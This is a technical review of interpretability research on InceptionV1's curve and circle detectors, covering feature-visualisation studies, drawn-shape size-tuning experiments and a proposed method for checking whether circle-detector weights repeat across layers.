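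In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. The references were nine highly activating and nine minimally activating images, either all synthetic or all photographs. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

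A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and newcomers. When participants saw only one highly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. Articles often present a detector similarly, with a single thumbnail.

The synthetic pictures are therefore informative, though less so than ordinary photographs. The test was also deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. A person who knew only that a channel responded to circles could often have picked the right photograph without knowing what size of circle it responded to most. Borowski and colleagues also used the channel objective, which fills the picture with copies of the feature.

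In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal argument directly. They took a photograph that excited a unit in InceptionV1, made two versions by covering a 90 by 90 pixel square in different places, and asked people which version would excite the unit more. They tested each kind of reference image on a separate group of 50 online participants. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds, and 60% with no reference images. Choosing the version that left the main object more visible was right 63% of the time.

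That is a poor result for a method valued for showing what causes a unit to activate. It is weaker evidence about circle detectors, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units only from the 3 by 3 and pooling branches. Voss and colleagues found every curve-related unit of mixed3b in the 5 by 5 branch, so the test cannot have included any of that layer's circle detectors. A 90-pixel square is also nearly as wide as those detectors' receptive field, so it could remove a circle but not show which part of the rim mattered.

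Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) posed the most serious challenge to feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first built networks with deliberately misleading visualisations. In InceptionV1 they added a small circuit that recognised synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy and sent them down a separate path. They could then make visualisations of the last layer show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody suspects that the original InceptionV1 was tampered with, but the experiment proves that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

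Geirhos and colleagues then checked the unmodified network. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows how the network processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as those photographs do. They scored this similarity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

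Every layer in the circle family is in those first two thirds. However, the experiment tested visualisations of last-layer units, which have many earlier layers where processing can go wrong, while a circle detector in mixed3b has only four layers before it. The check could easily be adapted to circle detectors by comparing how the earlier layers respond to the synthetic ring and to photographs of rings that excite the detector equally. Until someone does that, the result is a reason to be cautious about circle detectors but not evidence against them.

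Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical argument applies to units at any depth, and it matters most of their arguments for size. An ideal visualisation gives the image that excites a unit most, the image that excites it least, and the unit's activation for each. They proved that, for a general neural network, this information is not enough to predict the unit's response to any other image. For any prediction method, there is a unit that fits the same information but for which the prediction is wrong for at least one image by at least half the unit's activation range.

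Two circle detectors could therefore have identical visualisations because both respond best to the same 40-pixel ring, even if one barely responds at 50 pixels and the other still responds strongly at 80. The AlexNet channel that Hamblin and colleagues studied responds to many radii, so the second kind of detector is a realistic possibility. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with other methods, which is the right way to use it when looking for candidate circle detectors.

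More recent work has improved both the pictures and the tests. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a new visualisation method and tested it with 58 people, who judged, among other things, how well a picture of an inner neuron matched photographs that excited it. The new pictures also did best in a multiple-choice test similar to the earlier tests. Pictures that are easier to recognise help with sorting channels, but they still show only what excites a channel most.

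*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph test. When the highly activating reference images were replaced with ones from the middle of the unit's range, they should have told participants almost nothing. People still scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out one answer by seeing what the unit did not respond to. Borowski and colleagues showed minimally activating images in their main experiment, so this shortcut may have raised the 82% and 92% scores. It cannot explain the results with a single highly activating image, where photographs still did better.

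Instead of that test, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature would fire, or to describe the feature in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people for six newer networks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results do not isolate the synthetic image's effect. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network on which their clicks were least accurate, so when someone sorts channels by eye, their confidence that a channel detects circles is weak evidence that it does.

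### What photographs add, and what is still missing

Dataset examples complement visualisations because they show how the unit responds to the images it was trained on. They also cover the whole range of activation. Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve detector 3b:379 using crops from every level of activation, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 by hand without seeing how strongly the detector had responded. The strongest responses were to clear curves in the preferred orientation. Weaker responses were to curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative were to curves facing the other way.

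The detector fired in only about 11% of cases, and strong responses were much rarer. Because so many responses were weak, the researchers also weighted each activation by its size and frequency. By that measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the detector's output. Some of the rest was labelling error, because after hundreds of images Cammarata began to see afterimages and had trouble spotting faint curves.

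For a circle detector, this kind of survey could reveal a second, unrelated thing that excites the channel, which a single visualisation might miss. It could also catch a case like 4a:406. But photographs can be ambiguous. Many of the images that excited 3b:379 most were of clocks, and a clock face contains arcs in every orientation, a complete circle, numerals and hands. From the photographs alone, someone could conclude that the channel detects any of these.

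Cammarata and colleagues worked out which units in the previous layer had driven a curve detector's response. They multiplied each unit's activity by its weight to the detector and visualised the result. This showed the curves in the photographs, including faint ones that the hand labelling had missed. The same technique could show whether a circle detector was responding to the circle's rim or to something inside the circle.

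It is harder to determine from photographs which sizes of circle a detector responds to. Plotting its response against the diameter of the circle in each crop would mix the effect of size with those of texture, contrast and surroundings, because small circles are often eyes and large ones are often wheels or plates. Some sizes may also be rare in ImageNet, so a weak average response could just mean that there were few good examples. For the same reason, the largest circle among the top photographs may not be the largest the detector can respond to.

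Visualising a single neuron, with small shifts and little rescaling, can give a first estimate of the preferred diameter. Photographs can show whether the channel responds to circles in practice. Neither method shows how quickly the response falls as a circle shrinks or grows when only its size changes. Cammarata and colleagues had the same problem with curves because their photographs were not labelled with each curve's radius, so they drew their own curves.

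## Measuring the preferred size with drawn shapes

A researcher can draw a circle with an exact radius and vary that radius without changing the rest of the picture. Plotting a unit's response against the radius gives a size tuning curve. The curve peaks at the unit's preferred size, and its width shows how sensitive the response is to changes in size.

Neuroscientists have long used drawn shapes to study visual neurons in animals. Cammarata and colleagues adapted this approach to the curve detectors in mixed3b, and their experiments are the best available guide for testing circle detectors.

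### What drawn curves showed

Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of many orientations and radii, recorded each detector's response and displayed the results as a heatmap. The strongest responses were as much as 24 standard deviations above the detector's average on the dataset. The drawings that produced them had about the same orientation and curvature as the detector's feature visualisation, so in this case the visualisation was a fair guide to the preferred shape. The drawings contained no numerals or clock hands, so the detectors do not need these to respond.

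The strong responses formed a triangle on the heatmap because a detector responded to a wide range of orientations when the curve was tight and a narrow range when it was nearly straight. A tight curve turns through more angles, so it is more likely to include a segment at the detector's preferred orientation. Because a full circle includes curves facing every way, it can excite curve detectors as well as circle detectors, so a strong response to a circle is not enough to show that a unit detects circles.

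The detectors also responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They even responded partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. The radius of around 60 pixels that Olah and colleagues gave for these detectors is therefore only a rough guide to the curves they respond to.

This tolerance meant that the detectors might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test that, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The responses formed two streaks on the heatmap, one for each arm, and were strongest where the streaks met and the angle most resembled the preferred curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose each time and the space between the streaks filled in. The detectors do respond to curvature, but they also respond weakly to a straight line in the right place.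 A similar series for circles could start with a square and add sides until the polygon was almost round.

Results from drawings could be misleading because the network was trained on photographs. Cammarata's work with photographs for 3b:379 reduces this concern. He sorted them by hand into four groups (curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves), and the groups separated cleanly by the detector's response. Filling in the drawn curves or changing their colour made little difference, which agrees with the results from photographs.

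The heatmaps contained fine wisps, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature changed the response by several standard deviations. Using a single drawing at each radius could therefore give a false peak when measuring the preferred size, so averaging over several nearly identical drawings would be safer.

### The curve family in four layers

Cammarata and colleagues compared whole families using radial tuning curves, circular plots in which the direction from the centre shows the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance shows the strength of the response. They found curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a.

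Conv2d2 has concentric curve detectors, which prefer several curves with the same orientation, one inside another, and combed edge detectors, which respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. The researchers believed that the concentric detectors help later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. That seems plausible, since a unit that responds to several radii passes on little information about which one was present.

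The detectors in conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the researchers called echoes. In mixed3a the detectors prefer a single curve to a concentric set, but they still have echoes. In mixed3b the echoes are gone, although the family lacks detectors for some orientations, a gap that sparse autoencoders later helped fill. In mixed4a, units that look like curve detectors are often better described as object detectors. For example, 4a:406 responds to cup rims.

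The curve detectors in different layers therefore differ in more than size. A scaled copy of a conv2d2 detector would still prefer concentric curves and have an echo, but the mixed3b detectors have neither property. Cammarata and colleagues compared the layers by orientation and did not give a preferred radius for each layer, so there is no published measurement of the growth in size with depth, even in this well-studied family.

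Echoes could also affect the circle detectors. In the circuits that Olah and colleagues drew, the small circle detector in mixed3a takes its input from conv2d2 curves, which have echoes, while the large one in mixed4a takes its input from mixed3b curves, which do not. A ring of arcs that all face outwards, the pattern that evolute detectors respond to most strongly, might therefore weakly excite the small circle detector but not the large one. This prediction would fail if inhibitory weights cancel the echoes, and an experimenter could check it with one extra drawing.

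### The missing measurement for circles

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured size tuning curves for InceptionV1's circle detectors, in one layer or across several. The claim that deeper detectors prefer larger circles is still based on visualisations and the limits set by receptive fields.

Researchers have repeated the experiment with drawn curves several times, mostly to study orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand and found that these detectors roughly matched the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Gorton used the same kind of drawings to test features from sparse autoencoders, also varying radius and orientation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) plotted radial tuning curves for a vision transformer, which divides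 an image into patches and combines information between them. Each curve detector in the transformer's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full range of angles.

In the latest experiment with drawn shapes, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026, *Structuring Sparsity*) returned to InceptionV1 and varied orientation but not size. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a small group of directions instead of one. A single group stayed active for curves at every orientation, and they concluded that the separate curve detectors each capture part of one continuous feature. They also predicted that deeper layers should contain a richer code for contours, by analogy with V4, an area of the primate visual cortex whose neurons respond to a boundary's curvature and its position on the object. If so, a channel's preferred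 circle size might be one position along a continuous feature, and testing single channels would only sample points along it.

Studies of other networks have come closer to measuring size. *Beyond topography* (2025) presented rings of 13 different radii and fitted a bell curve to the responses of units that seemed to prefer one radius. A test of circle detectors would need almost the same drawings, but the study used them to measure eccentricity, the distance from the centre of the visual field at which a unit responds. A unit that responded to any bright patch far from the centre would also have preferred a large ring.

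The striped discs that Pan and colleagues showed to AlexNet and VGG16 also give size tuning curves. A disc still fills its centre as it grows, while the rim of a ring moves outwards, so discs and rings can give different preferred sizes for the same unit.

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) measured how fine a stripe pattern each layer preferred in eight network designs. Versions trained on a mixture of clear and strongly blurred photographs preferred coarser stripes than versions trained only on clear ones. Both versions of each design had the same layout, so the training images must also influence the pattern size that units prefer.

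*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) measured how broadly units in AlexNet and VGG-16 are tuned to size. It used pictures of a banana, a shoe and a car at many sizes, and recorded the range over which a unit's response stayed above half its peak. In AlexNet the most common range was about one octave, which is a doubling of size, and the widest was 4.6 octaves. In a separate test with six shapes, only a small minority of units preferred the same size for every shape. The units tested were in late layers, which respond to whole objects, so circle detectors may be tuned more narrowly or more broadly.

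### A ring test

The test proposed here adapts these methods to circles and does not come from a published study. It starts with five rings, each twice as large as the one before and drawn with a line one third as thick as its radius.

| Radius (pixels) | Line thickness (pixels) | Outer diameter (pixels) | First layer of the four whose widest field covers the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 | conv2d2 |
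| 6 | 2 | 14 | conv2d2 |
| 12 | 4 | 28 | mixed3a |
| 24 | 8 | 56 | mixed3a |
| 48 | 16 | 112 | mixed4a |

The experimenter draws each ring afresh because enlarging a picture of a small ring would blur it. The smallest ring covers only 7 by 7 pixels, so its outline needs intermediate shades of grey to look round. The rest of the image can follow *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* (2021), which showed striped discs between 5 and 45 pixels wide on a grey background, centred each on the unit's preferred location, and softened its edge so that the unit would not respond to the border. Averaging the responses to dark and light rings would also make sense.

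Each ring has to be centred on the neuron's receptive field, not on the image. The usual central neuron of mixed3b is 4 pixels off the image's centre in each direction, so a ring of radius 3 drawn at the image's centre would miss the middle of the receptive field altogether, while a ring of radius 48 would hardly be affected. Centring the rings on the image would therefore make every unit seem to prefer larger rings than it does.

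The response should be recorded before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The average value of 3b:379 before the ReLU is about −200, so a drawing could excite or inhibit the detector considerably without changing its output after the ReLU. Subtracting the response to a blank grey image and dividing by the standard deviation over the dataset puts different channels on a comparable scale.

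The experimenter then plots one curve per detector, with the radius on a logarithmic axis so that every doubling takes up the same distance. Suppose detector B is a copy of detector A that prefers circles *s* times as large. Then

response of B at radius *r* = *c* × response of A at radius *r*/*s*

where *c* allows for a difference in overall strength. Since log(*r*/*s*) = log *r* − log *s*, B's curve is A's curve moved to the right by log *s* and stretched vertically by *c*. If A peaks at a radius of 6 pixels and B at 24, B should respond to the 12-pixel ring with the same fraction of its peak as A does to the 3-pixel ring. A curve that has the right peak but falls off at a different rate would belong to a circle detector that isn't an exact scaled copy.

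Five radii are enough for a first look but too few for this comparison. If a detector's curve is bell-shaped, with the one-octave width that Tripp found most often, its response one octave from the peak is a sixteenth of the maximum. The five points could then show one high value and four low ones, from which we could learn little about the curve's shape. Four radii per octave would give 17 rings over the same range.

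### Telling a circle from a piece of its rim

A unit that detects only a piece of arc should give a broad or one-sided response curve. Its response rises as the ring grows and the rim comes to match the preferred arc, then may level off, because the curve detectors still respond to large radii and even straight edges. But the growing rim also moves away from the unit's centre and can leave the area where the unit responds, producing a peak that looks like a preferred size.

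A similar problem arose when El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy tested 80 neurons in monkeys with shapes of several sizes (*Contour Curvature As an Invariant Code for Objects in Visual Area V4*, 2016). Enlarging a shape with a bulge moved the bulge, so they also showed shapes of one fixed size at each of the shifted positions. The equivalent test for rings is to draw an arc of fixed radius at each distance where the rim of one of the five rings would fall. If the response curve for the arc peaks at the same distance as the curve for the rings, position explains the apparent preference for size.

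Drawing a quarter, half and three quarters of a ring would further distinguish circle detectors from arc detectors. A circle detector should respond more as the ring closes, while an arc detector should reach its maximum with one piece of the ring. Circle detectors should still respond somewhat to incomplete rings, especially in conv2d2.

El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy also asked whether V4 neurons respond to absolute curvature or to curvature relative to the size of the object. When a circle's radius doubles, its absolute curvature halves but its relative curvature stays the same. Relative curvature better described the responses of about 70% of the neurons, so these neurons kept their shape preferences when the size changed. Scaled copies of a circle detector would represent size differently. Each copy would respond to its own range of sizes, and together they would cover many sizes.

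The strength of a V4 neuron's response could still vary with size, so a peak in the ring test does not show which kind of curvature a unit uses. More shapes would help. The experimenter could show rings, squares and outward-facing arcs at every size, and arrange the responses in a table with a row for each shape and a column for each size. El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy scored similar tables with a separability index. It splits the table into simple patterns, each made by multiplying one profile of shapes by one profile of sizes, and measures how much of the whole the strongest pattern explains:

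separability = *σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …)

Here *σ*₁ is the strength of the largest pattern, *σ*₂ that of the next, and so on. A score of 1 means that the unit's relative responses to the shapes are the same at every size. A low score could come from a unit that responds most to rings when the shapes are small and to squares when they are large, so its place in the circle family would be doubtful.

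### Faults that can imitate a preferred size

Line thickness is the easiest thing to get wrong. If every line is 2 pixels thick, the ring of radius 3 is nearly a solid spot and the ring of radius 48 is a faint, thin outline, so the drawings differ in more than size. If the peak moves when the experimenter redraws the rings with thinner or thicker lines, the measurement has this fault. Scaling the thickness with the radius makes the rings exact copies at different sizes, but the largest ring's line is then 16 pixels thick, and a unit that responds to fine detail may respond to its inner and outer edges as two separate circles. Filled discs are a useful check because they have only one edge, though a unit that requires a hollow centre will not respond to them.

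The edge of the receptive field can create a more convincing illusion of a preferred size. Suppose every unit responded more to larger rings until the ring's outer edge left its field. With the line thickness used here, the apparent preferred radius would be 3/7 of the field's width, or about 8 pixels in conv2d2, 25 in mixed3a, 39 in mixed3b and 73 in mixed4a. The results would look just like a family of circle detectors whose preferred size grows with depth, even though no unit preferred a particular size.

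If a unit really prefers a certain size, its response should start to fall while the ring is still well inside the receptive field. If all the units in one branch peak at the same radius, close to the field's limit, the field is probably responsible. The drop caused by the field may be gradual, so the effective field needs measuring too. In mixed4a, the largest of the five rings is still well inside the full field, so if a unit's response is still rising at that ring, the test can't show where it peaks. Adding a ring of radius 68 would help, and its outer diameter of about 158 pixels would still fit in the field.

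Broad tuning causes a different problem, because detectors with different peaks can still respond to almost the same circles. If two detectors have bell-shaped curves that peak at radii of 12 and 24 pixels, and each curve is one octave wide at half its height, the detector of larger circles responds to the 12-pixel circle at about 6% of its maximum. If each curve is three octaves wide, it responds at about 73%, and enlarging a circle would not clearly move activity from one detector to the other. The distance between the peaks therefore has to be reported with the width of the curves.

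Lining up curves to compare them can also make them look more alike than they are. Pan and colleagues pointed out that averaging noisy tuning curves after lining up their highest points creates a peak, and they saw such peaks even in untrained networks. An experimenter could use half of the drawings to choose the shift between two circle detectors' curves and measure the match on the other half. Repeating this with channels that don't detect circles would show how much agreement arises by chance.

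The copy of the network also needs checking. Gorton found that Lucent's version of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. Gorton submitted a correction. It would be sensible to start by showing 3b:379 drawn curves like the published ones. If its responses don't match the known ones, the ring results would describe a different network from the original InceptionV1.

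## Checking that the weights repeat from one size to the next

Two circle detectors can have size tuning curves of the same shape even if the network builds them differently. One might combine short arcs, while the other responds to dark discs and also happens to fire for rings. Comparing the weights leading into each unit can distinguish the two cases.

### Reading a kernel

The weights of a convolutional layer are indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) fix the input and output channels, which leaves a small grid of numbers, and label each channel with its feature visualisation. In a 5 by 5 kernel, each of the 25 cells stands for a position relative to the output neuron. A positive number in the top middle cell means that activity in the input channel slightly above the neuron's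 centre excites the neuron.

In such a grid for curve detectors, the positive weights from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation lie along a curve, with zeros or small negative numbers around them. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a check for a matching piece of curve at every point along the larger one. Early detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights along the same path. If an early detector is slightly turned relative to the later one, its weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve where it fits better.

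In the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, which contains that layer's circle detectors, the weights come in two stages. A 1 by 1 convolution, called a bottleneck, squeezes the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32 mixtures, and the 5 by 5 convolution works on those. The mixtures are often hard to interpret, so researchers multiply the two stages together:

merged weight from *a* to *b* at a cell = sum over mixtures *k* of (weight from *a* to *k*) × (weight from *k* to *b* at that cell)

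Merging the weights ignores the ReLU between the stages. Suppose a mixture takes the activity of one curve detector, subtracts that of the detector facing the opposite way, and feeds a circle unit with a weight of 1. If the two activities are 2 and 5, the merged weights give −3, but in the real network the ReLU outputs 0. Merged weights can therefore overstate how strongly curves facing the wrong way inhibit a circle detector.

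Merging weights over more layers can also hide strong influences. Channel 345 of mixed3b detects object boundaries, with fine texture on either side. Some texture detectors two layers back influence it strongly, but they excite it by one route and inhibit it by another, so their merged weights nearly cancel. The same could happen when tracing a circle detector that accepts both dark and light rings back to detectors that distinguish dark from light, so it is safer to compare circle circuits one layer at a time.

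### How curves become circles and evolutes

The top of a ring is an arch and the bottom is a bowl, so in a circle circuit the detector for arch-shaped arcs has its positive weights near the top of the kernel, and the detector for bowl-shaped arcs has them near the bottom. Detectors for other orientations fill in the sides. Each detector's grid of weights has only a patch of positive cells, but together the patches form a ring.

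Moving every patch in a circle detector's kernel to the opposite side produces an evolute detector. The bowl is at the top and the arch at the bottom, so all the arcs face away from the centre. The circle and evolute detectors can use the same curve detectors with equally large weights, and only the positions of those weights differ. Adding up each curve detector's weights over the whole kernel would hide this difference.

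The earliest circle unit detects circles from edges instead. Olah and colleagues showed that it receives input from complex Gabor detectors, which respond to an edge at a particular angle, even if it shifts slightly and whichever side is dark. Edges at right angles to lines from the centre form a small circle, while edges along those lines excite a unit for diverging lines. The circle unit is probably the tiny one in conv2d2, since the complex Gabor detectors are in the layer before it.

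An edge looks the same after a half turn, so moving each edge detector's weights to the opposite side of the kernel would change nothing. With these inputs alone, the tiny circle detector can't tell a circle from an evolute. Curve detectors make that distinction possible for the later circle detectors.

### The repetition reported in 2020

Olah and colleagues reported that the small circle detector in mixed3a and the large one in mixed4a share one general pattern of weights, and that the medium evolute detector in mixed3b and the large one in mixed4a share another.

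They also gave the condition that exact repetition would satisfy:

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

Here *W*(*a* → *b*) is the weight from unit *a* to unit *b*, and *T* is a transformation such as a rotation. *T*(*a*) is the unit that detects the transformed version of whatever *a* detects. Some networks enforce this condition by design, and Olah and colleagues argued that ordinary networks approximately satisfy it after training.

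For a quarter turn, *T* leaves a circle detector unchanged but turns an arch detector into a detector for one side of the ring. The weights from the arch detector at the top should therefore equal the weights from the side detector at that side. For a change of size, *T*(*a*) is a detector of larger curves in a later layer and *T*(*b*) is a detector of larger circles. Distances within the kernel have to grow as well. If the larger circle is *s* times as wide, the condition becomes

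*W*(*a* → *b*, at distance *x*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*), at distance *sx*)

with *x* measured in image pixels. Exact equality is too much to ask between layers, because a unit with twice the activity and half the outgoing weight has the same effect. Only the pattern of weights should be compared.

### A ring made from eight curve detectors

The following example and the sizes calculated from it were derived for this report and are not published results. The example uses eight curve detectors, named after the part of the ring they match, in a 5 by 5 kernel. The columns and rows are numbered from the centre cell.

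| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | | top left | top | top right | |
| **1** | top left | | | | top right |
| **0** | left | | | | right |
| **−1** | bottom left | | | | bottom right |
| **−2** | | bottom left | bottom | bottom right | |

The top, bottom, left and right detectors each have a weight of 1 in one cell. Each diagonal detector has a weight of ½ in each of two cells, because a ring with a radius of two cells passes between them. If every detector responds with 1 to its own piece of the ring, a complete ring gives a total of 8, and an arch across the top three pieces gives 3. With a bias of −4, a constant added to the total, the unit would respond to the ring but not to the arch.

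Neighbouring cells are as far apart as the stride of the layer below, which is 8 pixels for mixed3a and mixed3b and 16 for mixed4a. The same pattern therefore produces rings of different sizes. The table also includes 3 by 3 kernels, where the ring is the eight cells around the centre. The table gives a range because some cells are slightly farther from the centre than others.

| Input and output layers | Kernel | Cell spacing (pixels) | Ring radius (pixels) |
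|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d1 to conv2d2 | 3 by 3 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| conv2d2 to mixed3a | 3 by 3 | 8 | 8 to 11 |
| conv2d2 to mixed3a | 5 by 5 | 8 | 16 to 18 |
| mixed3a to mixed3b | 5 by 5 | 8 | 16 to 18 |
| mixed3b to mixed4a | 5 by 5 | 16 | 32 to 36 |

With the same 5 by 5 pattern, the ring in mixed4a is exactly twice as wide as the one in mixed3a. Pooling keeps other proportions the same too, since the pooling before mixed3a allows an arc to shift by about 4 pixels and the pooling before mixed4a allows about 8. If the input curves are also twice as large, the whole arrangement has doubled in size, and the weights satisfy the symmetry condition without any change in pattern.

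There is no pooling between mixed3a and mixed3b, so the same 5 by 5 pattern puts the arcs at the same distance in both layers. The ring can then grow only if the input detectors prefer larger curves. Suppose the kernel places the arcs at a radius *ρ*, the input detectors prefer curves of radius *r*, and the response falls off as a bell curve when either the position or the curvature is wrong. If the widths of the two bell curves are *p* for position and *q* for the curve's radius, the unit responds best to a ring of radius

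(*q*²*ρ* + *p*²*r*) / (*p*² + *q*²)

If *ρ* is 16 pixels and *r* doubles from 16 to 32, the preferred radius rises to 24 pixels when the two tolerances are equal, but only to about 19 when the detectors are twice as tolerant about radius as about position. The curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii, so the second case may be closer to the truth, and doubling the size of the input curves would then enlarge the ring by much less than a factor of two.

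A detector can also respond to larger shapes by using a wider kernel. The circle detectors of mixed3a may well be in its 3 by 3 branch, since its 5 by 5 branch has no curve detectors. Going from a 3 by 3 kernel in mixed3a to a 5 by 5 kernel in mixed3b would increase the radius from about 8 to 16 pixels even with the same spacing. The weights would still form a ring in both layers, but the experimenter would have to enlarge the smaller kernel before comparing the two.

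The calculation also shows a mismatch in mixed4a. The kernel's corner cells have their centres only about 45 pixels from the middle, so a ring with the 60-pixel radius given for mixed3b's curve detectors would pass outside the centres of all the cells. A circle unit in mixed4a must either respond most strongly to a smaller ring than those curves suggest or use arcs that lie away from the centres of the curve detectors' fields.

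### Scoring the match

No published study appears to have scored how well the circle circuits match. A simple method would use drawn curves to pair the curve detectors in conv2d2 with those in mixed3b that have the same orientation. Each circle unit would then have a list of 200 merged weights, one for each of eight orientations in each of 25 cells, and the score would be the correlation between the lists for the small and large circles.

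In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) used a related score to compare features in mixed3b. Gorton trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on the layer's activity in response to 32 rotated and reflected versions of each image. The score for two features was their highest cosine similarity, which is closely related to correlation, across the 32 transformations. Features grouped by this score largely fell into the families that people had already found by hand.

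Gorton suggested extending the method to scaling but did not test it. For circle circuits, fixing the alignment beforehand would be better, because choosing the best of 32 would also raise the scores of unrelated units.

The baseline is the correlation between random pairs of units, one from each layer. If the 200 weights were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Neighbouring weights in real kernels are often similar, so the true spread is probably wider and has to be measured. The random units should come from the same branches as the circle detectors and use the same curve inputs.

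A score well above chance can still mislead. A unit with equal positive weights from all eight curve detectors in all 12 cells of the example's ring responds to curves of any orientation near the rim. Yet its weights have a correlation of about 0.25 with those of the ideal circle. Subtracting each cell's average weight over the eight orientations removes this false match.

Evolutes are a harder control than random units because they use the same inputs as circles. If the weights are all positive or zero, the ideal circle and evolute have a correlation of about −0.06. If each unit also has equally strong inhibition from curves facing the wrong way, the correlation is −1. A convincing result would therefore have high scores for pairs of circles and for pairs of evolutes, and low scores for mixed pairs.

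Research on newer networks shows why a few similar-looking kernels prove little. Depthwise-separable networks apply one spatial filter to each channel, then mix the channels in a separate step. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues found that filters in the deep layers of these networks remain general instead of specialising in particular classes. Their 2025 follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, found that most of the thousands of filters are rescaled and shifted versions of just eight.

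*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) replaced those eight filters with idealised mathematical ones, such as a blur, a sharpening filter and filters that measure a change in brightness. With these, a reduced version of the ConvNeXt network did almost as well on ImageNet as with filters learned from scratch. ConvNeXt's filters are 7 by 7 cells at every depth, but the grid becomes coarser between stages. As in the ring example, the wider spacing makes each filter cover a larger part of the image in later stages.

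InceptionV1 is different because it can learn a separate kernel for every pair of channels, within the limits set by its bottlenecks. The findings still suggest that similar kernels can recur throughout a network for reasons unrelated to circles. To show that circle circuits match, we therefore have to check that each curve detector's weights are in the right part of the ring.

The claim that the weights repeat would fail if pairs of circle detectors scored no higher than random pairs, or if circle detectors matched evolute detectors as well as they matched each other. It would also be in doubt if curve detectors supplied only a small share of the input to one of the circle detectors. The small circle detector in mixed3a, for instance, also receives input from the tiny circle detector. If the large circle detector has no similar input from smaller circle detectors in mixed3b, the two circuits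 differ in a way that the curve score does not measure.

### What the diagrams leave out

Olah selected the published circuits as illustrations, so they can't show how typical the pattern is. A related diagram shows early curve detectors feeding later ones, and the article says its authors chose units with clean weights and even spacing to make the structure easy to see. A fair test would cover every circle detector in each layer, including those whose weights look messy.

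The diagrams also show mainly the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges a long tail of small ones and leaves open how much they matter. Hamblin and colleagues' pruning method could test this. It ranks kernels by their estimated effect on a unit, removes the lowest-ranked ones and compares the unit's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after. For one channel in AlexNet, they kept only 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it, and its responses still closely followed the originals. Other channels lost their original behaviour much earlier in the pruning, so a circle circuit may not be as compact.

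They also pruned the network separately for two differently oriented arcs that excited the concentric-circle channel. The two resulting circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels. This fits the idea that the channel detects different parts of a rim through different curve detectors.

Some curve features share a channel. Gorton examined a channel in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations and found that it splits mainly into two ordinary curve features and a weaker feature that responds to both orientations together. A weight from this channel to a circle unit therefore combines the contributions of two parts of the circle's rim. An experimenter can separate them by calculating a weight for each feature as the sum of the weights from its channels, each multiplied by that channel's proportion in the feature.

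The hand-built curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* are the best evidence that researchers can understand a circuit by reading its weights. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, traces the steps from simple edge filters through lines and early curves to full curve detectors. Rabiza takes the close match between the hand-built and learned detectors as a sign that the researchers broke the circuit down correctly. The hand-built network has about 50,000 weights and handles colour and texture less well than the original.

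The step from lines to curves also occurs outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that detectors for lines at different angles feed into curve detectors in three vision transformers. It did not examine whether the curves then form circles, or whether the circuits repeat at different sizes.

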